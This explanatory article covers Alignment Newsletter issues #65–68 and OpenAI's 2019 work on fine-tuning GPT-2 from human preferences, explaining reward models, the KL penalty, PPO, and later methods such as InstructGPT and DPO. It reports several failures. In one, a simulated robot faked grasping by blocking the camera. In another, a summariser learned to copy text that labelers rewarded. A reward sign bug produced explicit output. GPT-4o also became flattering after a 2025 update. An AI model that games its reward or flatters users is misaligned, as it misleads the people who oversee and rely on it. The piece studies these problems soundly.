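# The Alignment Newsletter, issues #65 to #68 (September and October 2019), and OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-2 from human preferences

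## What was the Alignment Newsletter, and what did these four issues contain?

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of new research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them want. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018 while a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and it ran to 173 issues before it lapsed in 2022. Issues #65 to #68 came out on four successive Mondays in September and October 2019. That September, OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, which used people's choices between samples of text to further train the language model GPT-2. Most chatbots are now trained with some version of this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The newsletter covered the paper in one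 entry, the sixth of nine in issue #67.

### The newsletter, its readers and its staff

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the running list of issues on the discussion site LessWrong, dates the first issue to 9 April 2018. That issue went to Shah and one test address. The newsletter had 889 subscribers a year later and 2,443 by April 2021, according to Shah's *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* (2021). Over those two years, the share who opened each email fell from just over half to about 39%, but the number of opens roughly doubled, from 450 to 950. The reference entry *Alignment Newsletter* on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, lists more than 2,600 subscribers for May 2022.

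In 2019 Shah guessed that even if most technical safety and strategy researchers had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the subscribers. To find out who the others were, he drew 25 names at random. Six were researchers who had shown no public interest in existential risk, and only four belonged to the community that works on such risks. He could not easily find five of the others, and the rest were students, startup people and sympathetic AI researchers. Shah wrote mainly for technical safety researchers, relied on jargon they shared, and said he was surprised that anyone else found the newsletter useful.

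By the summer of 2019, Shah had a backlog of more than 100 articles and was publishing the newsletter only every other week (Shah, 2019, *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*). He wanted writers who would each produce at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month, and said he might be able to pay them, though he hadn't worked out how. He also wanted a wider range of opinions, because he thought he had developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and had become worse at reading other people's posts from their point of view.

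Applications closed on 6 September. On 28 September the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group where Shah was a student, published a notice of the outcome, *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). The newsletter now had eight active summarisers, a formal application process and a set of standard procedures. Georg Arndt had taken over from Shah as publisher, the person who assembles each issue and sends it out. The notice opens by describing "a team of people paid to summarize content", but according to its details, everyone who helped had the option of being paid, and it is unclear how many accepted.

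Issues #65 to #68 therefore came out in the middle of a changeover. Eight people other than Shah signed summaries in #67 and #68, which fits CHAI's count. The newsletter was also weekly again. In 2021, Shah judged that the new contributors had done what he hoped for, although by then more than half of them had stopped writing and he was again writing most of the text himself.

In issue #172, which Robert Miles read for the newsletter's audio version, the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, Shah apologized for a long hiatus. He said he had been busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He meant to resume but would not promise a weekly schedule. Shah's list of issues ends with #173, on new language models from the AI company DeepMind. The podcast's directory dates the audio of that issue to 21 July 2022.

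### How an issue worked

Each issue opened with a few highlights, then covered the remaining items under subject headings such as "Interpretability" or "Reinforcement learning". A full entry began with the paper or blog post's title and authors and the summariser's first name, followed by the summary and then a separate, signed opinion. Shah often added a second opinion below someone else's. Some entries were shorter. In Alignment Newsletter #68, one paper about agents that play Atari games is listed with only its title and authors.

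Alignment Newsletter #67 contains two signed opinions on the GPT-2 paper, rather than a single view from the newsletter as a whole. A contributor named Sudhanshu, who had probably joined within the previous few weeks, wrote the summary and the longer opinion. Shah's opinion is two sentences long.

In the 2021 retrospective, Shah divided the summaries into "advertisements", which stated a problem and the results so that readers could decide whether to read the paper, and "explanations", which also conveyed the main ideas so that readers might not need to. He thought he had moved over time from advertisements towards explanations. The GPT-2 entry is mostly an advertisement, since it gives the findings in some detail but covers the training method in one sentence.

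### The four issues

| Issue | Date (2019) | Title |
|---|---|---|
| #65 | 23 September | Learning useful skills by watching humans "play" |
| #66 | 30 September | Decomposing robustness into capability robustness and alignment robustness |
| #67 | 7 October | Creating environments in which to study inner alignment failures |
| #68 | 14 October | The attainable utility theory of impact |

Issues #65 and #66 appeared in September, and #67 and #68 in October. The dates come from time-stamped listings of LessWrong posts. GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative front end for that site, lists #65 at 17:30 UTC on 23 September, and its later listings date #67 to 7 October (GreaterWrong) and #68 to 17:00 UTC on 14 October (GreaterWrong). The date of #66 comes from the list of incoming links beneath *2-D Robustness*, a short post about how trained systems fail in unfamiliar situations. All four issues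 came out on Mondays, but #69, a bonus issue on Stuart Russell's new book about AI safety, came out on Saturday, 19 October.

The titles of #67 and #68 come from their highlights, and #67 continues a topic from #66. Issue #66 had described two ways a trained system can go wrong in a new situation. It may break, or it may stay competent but pursue a goal that nobody intended. The second is a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the model pursues a different objective from the one it was trained on. Both highlights in #67 proposed experiments to produce such failures on purpose in small artificial environments, where researchers could study them. Next came entries on iterated amplification, a training scheme explained below, and then another on inner alignment. The GPT-2 paper came after these, under the heading "Learning human intent", along with a paper about describing the differences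 between two images.

Shah's account of how he chose highlights suggests that this placement was not a judgment on the paper's importance. He highlighted items that seemed good for other alignment researchers to know about, which he distinguished from how useful the work was to the world. He wrote that progress on a known subproblem "like learning from human feedback could be very important" and still not be worth telling the field about. He wrote this eighteen months later, when he had also become more selective, so it is not direct evidence of what he was thinking in October 2019. But the GPT-2 paper fits the description well, because anyone who followed alignment research already knew the basic method from work on games and simulated robots.

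### Language models and reinforcement learning

Sudhanshu wrote the entry for readers who already knew how language models work. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. It can also write, by predicting a piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer version. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was trained on about eight million web pages. It came in several sizes, and the version in the preferences paper has 774 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

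A model of this kind continues a text as a web page would be likely to, which may not be what the user wanted. Given a news article, it might produce more of the article or a string of reader comments when the user wanted a summary. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further for a narrower purpose. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good output that people have written.

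Reinforcement learning can train a program without examples, as long as there is a way to score what it does. The program, called an agent, acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The part that chooses the actions is called the policy, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. In the video game Pong, for example, the actions are movements of the paddle and the reward is the points won or lost. The same method applies to text, though slightly less naturally. The language model is the policy, each piece of text it writes counts as an action, and the reward comes at the end of the passage.

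The reward is hard to define. Pong has a built-in score, but no formula measures whether a summary is good. Researchers can write a stand-in, such as a count of the words a summary shares with a reference version, but with enough training a policy will tend to find ways to score well without doing what they meant. People could score every passage themselves, though reinforcement learning can easily use hundreds of thousands of attempts, far more than anyone would pay people to read.

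### Learning a reward from comparisons

The GPT-2 paper used a method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. In this method, people teach a second network, called the reward model, to do the scoring. The reward model learns from comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either a consistent score.

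Their system ran three processes at the same time. The agent acted in its environment, using reinforcement learning to increase the reward that the current reward model predicted. The system showed a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and the person picked the better one, called it a tie, or declined to judge. The reward model trained on the accumulated choices, and the agent went on learning from the updated model.

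To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues assumed a simple relation between the two. Let R(A) be the total reward that the model predicts over clip A, and R(B) the total for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Equal totals give a probability of one half. If A's total is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The method also allows for human error by assuming that people answer at random a tenth of the time.

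With 700 human comparisons, agents on a set of simulated robotics tasks came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. Atari games took about 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's own score, apparently because people gave credit for getting nearer to other cars, whereas the game rewarded only overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent failed to clear the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge. People tend to remember the backflip, which a simulated one-legged robot learned without anyone having to define the movement, from about 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

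Two failures from the same project are relevant to OpenAI's later work with text. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, instead of gathering more as the agent changed, the reward model became unreliable on new kinds of behaviour. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The other failure arose because a reward model can learn only from what the human judges believe they see. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to the person watching to be grasping it.

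That second problem gets worse as tasks get harder to check, and OpenAI had longer-term schemes in mind for it. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and passing those to copies of a model. A new model is trained to give the resulting answers directly, then becomes the helper in the next round. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge and training rewards the winner, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. OpenAI presented the GPT-2 experiments as a step towards both, as Alignment Newsletter #67 noted at the end of its summary. Both schemes rely on people and models exchanging questions and arguments in ordinary language, and none of the models in the 2017 experiments could write a sentence.

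## How did OpenAI train GPT-2 on human preferences?

### Why move from games to language?

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues argued that people will probably have to use words to give AI systems complicated real-world goals, because people express ideas about values through language. They also had amplification and debate in mind, since both use language. OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (19 September 2019), gives "don't lie" as an example of a criterion that training can include once reward learning works on text.

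There was also a practical reason to train on human preferences. Researchers had used reinforcement learning on text for years, but mostly with a formula as the reward, such as ROUGE, the standard word-overlap score for summaries. Ziegler and colleagues cited earlier work in which training on ROUGE alone made the writing worse. Supervised fine-tuning has a different weakness, because the model is trained only on text that people wrote. Training therefore doesn't correct the mistakes the model makes when it continues from its own text.

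Most of the techniques already existed. The learned reward came from the 2017 work on games and robots, and Natasha Jaques and colleagues had already used a KL penalty, explained below, on music and dialogue. At the same time, a group led by Florian Böhm was learning a reward for summaries from human ratings. Ziegler and colleagues combined these ideas with a large pretrained language model. GPT-2 could already write fluent English, so the human choices were needed only to steer it.

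### Four samples and a choice

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of four tasks. In two of them, the model continued an excerpt from a book, and the continuation was supposed to be positive and happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from the discussion site Reddit. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read", a common label for summaries on Reddit) after the text and let the model continue. The book continuations were 24 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model predicts), and the summaries were at most 75.

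For each prompt, the original model wrote four samples, and a labeler picked the best. For the two book tasks, the original model was GPT-2 after some extra training on books. The labelers worked through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The researchers gave the company written instructions and about 100 examples they had judged themselves. A good summary, for instance, had to state the important points accurately and make sense on its own.

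Labelers had to read the prompt anyway, so showing them four samples instead of two got more information from each of them. The researchers had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but two good labelers could use the scale quite differently, and scores drifted as the policy's writing changed. A careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy when most scores were 7s and 8s.

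Even a straight choice was noisy. Two of the researchers picked the same sample just over 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. Two labelers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. (The main text of the paper presents these last two figures as agreement between researchers and labelers, but the appendix puts that at 44% and 38%.)

### The reward model

The reward model began as a copy of the original language model, because it needed to handle language before it could learn preferences. The researchers replaced the copy's output layer with a randomly initialized one that produces a single number for each pair of prompt and continuation.

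Call the prompt x, the four samples y₀ to y₃, and the number of the labeler's choice b. The reward model gives each sample a score r(x, y). For one choice, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log [ exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)) ]

The sum in the denominator runs over all four samples, and training averages the loss over all the labelers' choices. The fraction, called a softmax, turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two samples, it reduces to the formula from 2017. Ziegler and colleagues printed the equation without the minus sign. That must be a slip, because minimising their version would train the reward model to give the labeler's choice the lowest possible probability.

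Suppose the scores are 1.0, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.0, and the labeler chose the first sample. The exponentials are about 2.72, 1.22, 0.61 and 1.00, which add up to 5.55. The first sample therefore gets a probability of 2.72 / 5.55 = 0.49, and the loss is −log 0.49 = 0.71. A reward model that gave all four samples the same score would have a loss of log 4, or 1.39, so this one has learned something, but it still gives about an even chance that the labeler would choose a different sample. The next training step will raise the first score and lower the other three, lowering the second sample's the most because it was the highest of the three.

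The researchers trained the reward model on each choice only once, because they had few labels and feared overfitting, where a model memorises its examples instead of learning a general pattern. They then shifted and rescaled the scores so that samples from the original model had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A text that scores 2.0 is thus two standard deviations above the original model's average.

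OpenAI also tried using one network as both reward model and policy, which would have saved computation and might have made the reward model harder to exploit. With at most 60,000 labelled examples for the reward model and two million practice texts for the policy, they could not keep the network good at both jobs without overfitting the labels.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The policy also started as a copy of the original model. Ziegler and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In PPO, the policy generates a batch of texts. Over several rounds of adjustment, the algorithm then raises the probability of choices that led to better scores than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Once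 a choice's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, from its value at the start of the batch, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective PPO maximizes. This limits how much a single batch can change the policy.

That limits each step, but a run of two million texts had roughly 2,000 to 4,000 batches, and enough small steps could take the policy anywhere. A second mechanism ties it to the original model. PPO does not train on the reward model's score alone, but on

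R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for text y after prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y after x, and ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. The logarithm is natural. β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the original model, and R(x, y) is the score minus that penalty.

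If a text scores 2.0 and the policy is 20 times likelier than the original model to write it, the deduction with β = 0.1 is 0.1 times the logarithm of 20, or about 0.30, which leaves a reward of about 1.70. There is no deduction when both models are equally likely to write the text, and the reward rises slightly when the policy is less likely to write it. The KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which here is the average of the log ratio over texts the policy writes.

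Without the penalty, the policy produced gibberish. The researchers showed this in a test where a classifier trained on Amazon reviews stood in for the labelers and rewarded text that sounded like a positive review. Given the opening of a love scene, the policy trained without the penalty wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores for text this strange probably meant very little, and nothing discouraged the policy from writing it. A bonus for varied output led to nonsense as well. In the book tasks, the researchers asked labelers to judge only mood or description, and relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

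But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. It does little about the reward model's mistakes on ordinary text, because the policy can exploit those without moving far.

For summaries, the researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the book tasks, they set a target KL divergence and adjusted β automatically to reach it, because runs with the same β had sometimes ended up at very different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. β rose by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and fell by up to 2% when it was below. The target was 10 for the sentiment task. A log ratio of 10 means that a continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the original model, which is an average factor of about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

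Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of the code OpenAI released, explains that the code subtracts the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score only at the last token, a detail the paper leaves out. The total is the same, but the per-token penalties give PPO more information about which words moved away from the original model. One reward was not learned from people. The researchers gave a flat −1 to any book continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, because they wanted to show labelers something like complete sentences.

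### New labels during training

A reward model trained only on the original model's samples becomes less reliable as the policy changes, a problem that also arose in the 2017 experiments. Ziegler and colleagues therefore ran some experiments "online", with labelers judging new samples from the current policy throughout training. In "offline" runs, all the labels came from the original model's samples.

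In an online run, OpenAI retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting again from the original language model and using every label so far. They collected three-quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point. If the labelers fell behind, training paused. According to OpenAI's announcement, a label usually arrived about 30 minutes after the model wrote the sample.

Online collection mattered for summaries but not for the book tasks, and it was difficult to run. A bug in any part could break the whole run, and by the time Scale AI identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's choices. The researchers concluded that they should work in batches next time: collect labels, train the reward model, train the policy against it with the reward model frozen, then collect labels on the new policy and repeat.

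### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the recipe to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, and called the result InstructGPT. They wrote that their method followed Ziegler and colleagues and a 2020 OpenAI project on summarisation. The table compares the two versions.

| Part of the recipe | GPT-2 paper (2019) | InstructGPT (2022) |
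|---|---|---|
| Task | A separate policy for each of four tasks | One policy for many kinds of instruction |
| Starting point | A pretrained model, with extra training on books for two tasks | GPT-3 after fine-tuning on answers that labelers wrote |
| Labeler's job | Pick the best of four | Rank between four and nine |
| Reward model's loss | Softmax over the four samples | Average over every pair in the ranking |
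| Reward model's size | 774 million parameters, like the policy | 6 billion, whatever the size of the policy |
| Policy training | PPO | PPO |
| KL penalty | Distance from the original model | Distance from the fine-tuned GPT-3 |
| Other training signal | None | Continued training on pretraining text, in the main version |
| Samples for comparison | From the original model, or also from the current policy | Mostly from fine-tuned models, some from PPO policies |

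Starting from a supervised model was probably the most important change. Picking the best of four samples helps only if at least one of them is good, and GPT-3 often continued an instruction instead of following it. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. Labelers preferred this supervised model to plain GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and preferred the PPO models to the supervised one. The example answers therefore accounted for a good part of the improvement, but not all of it. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning for summaries, but only as a variant of their main method.

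Labelers provide more comparisons from the same reading if they rank all the answers instead of only picking the best. Picking the best of four answers settles three of the six possible pairs. Ranking all four settles all six, and ranking nine settles 36. Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this and took less computation.

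PPO had made the models worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the training recovered most of the loss without making labelers like the answers less.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most of these labelers came from the group whose preferences were used to train the models, but labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

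### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI still used the same broad sequence in 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT models go through supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people or existing models, and then reinforcement learning. Instead of a single reward model, OpenAI now used a weighted mixture of signals about whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. OpenAI published this account after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It started withdrawing the update after three days. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, took the episode as a reminder that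 RLHF and related methods were still "absolutely central to current models".

The largest departure from the 2019 recipe is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, but it comes from the same mathematics. For any reward r and penalty strength β, the policy that earns the highest penalised reward on average is

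π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues had used this formula in 2019 to check how close PPO came to the best possible policy in the test with Amazon reviews. DPO turns it around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

so every policy implies a reward. The last term is the same for any two answers to one prompt and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out, putting the difference into the pairwise preference formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the original model. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, it is

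loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺|x) / ρ(y⁺|x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻|x) / ρ(y⁻|x) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times likelier to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. The two terms differ by 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37, which corresponds to a 59% chance that a person prefers y⁺ and a loss of 0.53. The log ratio from the KL penalty is still there, but it now does the reward model's job as well. In this form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, as the offline runs of 2019 did.

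DPO is now common in models whose developers publish their methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The order isn't settled, though. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). OpenAI also offers DPO to customers, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini.

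Some of these recipes rely less on human labelers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the developers took one answer from a large model and one from a much smaller model, and counted the large model's as better without anyone comparing them. For another 125,000, they used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. The paper also found that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage, so taking people out of the comparison does not prevent this kind of failure. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps a stage called RLHF, with a learned reward model and a penalty for long answers, but it uses a reward model that another group had already released and no new human labels.

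For tasks with checkable answers, developers can do without learned preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule checks, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is right, which gives the model a score similar to the built-in one in Pong. Some developers still use PPO for this kind of training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a three-stage recipe that ends with verifiable rewards and uses PPO for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. A popular related method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt with one another instead of training a network to estimate the expected score. *WildTrace* (2026) used GRPO with groups of eight answers on an Olmo 3 model and kept PPO's limit on how far each update can go.

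Summaries still have no such rule. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), researchers tried to train a model to summarise patient records accurately. A second model checked the claims in several candidate summaries against the evidence. The researchers used its verdicts to choose the better and worse summary in each pair, then trained the summariser on those pairs with DPO.

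## What did the experiments find, and did the newsletter read them well?

A few thousand human choices were enough to make GPT-2 write more cheerful or more descriptive prose. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied sentences from the text it was supposed to summarise, though the labelers liked these summaries.

### Continuing a story

For the two book tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a dataset of text from books. To compare two models, they had both continue 1,024 unseen excerpts, and three labelers chose the better continuation by majority vote. After learning from 5,000 choices, the policy beat the original model on 88% of excerpts for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

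More labels made little difference. Policies trained on 5,000 and 20,000 choices came out about even. For sentiment, even 2,500 choices gave good results.

The researchers also trained a policy on the score from the Amazon review classifier instead of human choices. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices for 77% of excerpts. The classifier had learned to recognize positive product reviews, and its score was evidently a poor guide to whether a passage in a novel is happy.

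The samples suggest how the policy did it. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The policeman smiles in all three of the random continuations the paper prints from the sentiment policy, and in none of the three from the original model. Adding a smile is a simple way to cheer up a scene, but it fits the instructions, which asked for "positive and happy".

### Summaries made of copied sentences

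For the summaries, the researchers cut each article from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and each Reddit post from the TL;DR dataset to 500 tokens. They trained the main policy on 60,000 choices by labelers, which they collected as training went on. The table gives the share of texts on which labelers preferred this policy's summary to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
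| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Same number of labels, collected offline | 64% | 65% |
| Half as many labels, collected online | 40% | 62% |
| Reference summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Some of this is noise. Doubling the labels is unlikely to have made Reddit summaries worse, and the researchers didn't believe it had. (The paper's introduction also puts the online policy's win rate over the offline one on Reddit at 71%, not 64%.) The last two rows are harder to dismiss. A modest language model beat human writers almost every time but lost to lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences.

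The policy also copied most of its summary sentences straight from the source text, 71% of them for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. For the reference summaries, the figures are about 1% and 3%, according to the table in OpenAI's announcement. Given an article about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the policy copied one sentence about the weather that had grounded the plane and another about an overnight stop that had stretched to two and a half weeks.

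The policy didn't always copy from the start of the text. Its summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". The original model also skipped these openings, so the policy may not have learned this apparent good judgment from the labelers, and the reward model may have taught it only to copy.

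Copying did have one advantage, which was accuracy. To measure this, the researchers checked 30 summaries per model on each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

| Model | Sentences copied whole (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) | Average ROUGE score (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 10.6 / 20.6 |
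| Supervised | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 11.9 / 31.1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 12.5 / 31.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only (the main policy) | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | 11.2 / 28.7 |

The models that paraphrased did it badly. They swapped names, or merged sentences in ways that made them false.

### Why the labelers rewarded copying

The instructions asked for accuracy and told labelers to mark down anything that didn't appear in the text, but they didn't mention copying. Before this training, GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, and the copied sentences were usually true. Labelers picked those samples, the reward model learned to score them highly, and PPO made them more common. On this account, the labelers followed OpenAI's instructions, which were incomplete.

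Ziegler and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, because it doesn't account for labelers preferring copied text to accurate summaries written by people. They looked at the reference summaries and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected that labelers were saving time, since they could spot a copied sentence at a glance but had to read the article with some care to check a paraphrase. OpenAI's announcement describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it".

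The agreement figures weakly support this suspicion. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, while on sentiment they agreed with the researchers more often. One would expect roughly this pattern if labelers shared a shortcut for summaries that the researchers didn't use. But the comparisons with researchers used 100 queries per task, with an uncertainty of about five percentage points, and the samples came from the original model, which copied much less.

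### The sign error

The other failure came from a bug. A reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy towards text that labelers would hate.

Normally that would ruin the text altogether, and somebody would notice gibberish. PPO maximises the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Reversing the sign of that total turns the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the original model, and the language falls apart. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues describe this only briefly, and the outcome makes sense if the two reversals cancelled for the penalty while the score changed sign just once. In that case, PPO was maximising

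−r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

For example, a text with a score of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.30 should have received a reward of 1.70, but the bug made it −2.30. A text with a score of −2.0 and the same penalty received the 1.70 instead. The penalty still kept the prose fluent.

The policy was learning to write happy continuations, and the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, whatever its mood. The reward model therefore scored explicit text very low, and the bug turned that low score into a very high reward. The policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. If this run collected labels online, the labelers would have made the problem worse by following their instructions, since each rejection of an explicit sample taught the reward model to recognise such text more reliably.

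The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Labelers were well placed to see what was going wrong but had no way to stop the run. The researchers wrote that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line signal a problem and stop production, could have prevented this.

### What the newsletter reported

Sudhanshu's summary in issue #67 is mostly accurate. It describes the results as mixed, gives the right numbers of labels, reports the sign error, and notes the need for clearer tasks and labelling procedures. It also says that the summariser performed about as well as lead-3, which is close but slightly generous, since lead-3 won on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

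The entry doesn't mention copying, which is a strange omission because both the paper's abstract and the first paragraph of OpenAI's announcement do. As a result, the comparison with lead-3 reads like a complaint that it took 60,000 labels to match a trivial rule. The tie is much less surprising once the copying is mentioned, since the policy had learned a slightly more selective version of the same rule. The omission also removes the main reason for the request for better labeling. A reader of the entry would gather that the labels were noisy, when the more worrying possibility was that labelers were consistently rewarding the wrong thing.

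Sudhanshu also wrote that "external examiners" had judged the book continuations. They were external to OpenAI but came from the same pool of Scale AI labelers whose choices had trained the models. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high win rate shows that the policy learned to please these labelers, but not whether they had good taste.

In the opinion below the summary, Sudhanshu wanted automated labelers that would get more out of each human judgment, but thought their robustness needed more study before anyone relied on them in a scheme like amplification. That caution was sensible, because an automated labeler trained on these choices would probably also have learned to reward copying, and would have applied the rule far more often than people could.

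Shah liked that people had judged the results, which seemed to him "significantly more robust" than any automated metric researchers could come up with, and he hoped others would do the same. His view holds up fairly well for the metrics of the time. ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, so a summary can score well even if it gets the names the wrong way round. On Reddit posts, the supervised model scored higher on ROUGE than the main policy, but the researchers found only 8 of its 30 summaries accurate, against 26 for the policy, and the labelers preferred the policy 97% of the time.

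But it was an odd paper to draw that lesson from without a qualification. Its human judges preferred the main policy's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts, and the researchers thought the judges were wrong. They found the problem through their own reading and an automated count of copied sentences. That count would make a terrible training target, but it helped reveal a problem that three labelers voting on a thousand texts had missed.

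### Working more closely with labelers

OpenAI tested this diagnosis in its next attempt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models on about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, a similar number to 2019, but took much more care over each one. They paid labelers by the hour, which weakened the incentive to rush. They also paid new labelers to train and gave them feedback on their choices. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each of its two summaries seemed to mean, which made vague summaries easier to catch. Researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest labelers.

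Labelers then agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another (77% and 73% of the time). These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because they come from choices between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%.

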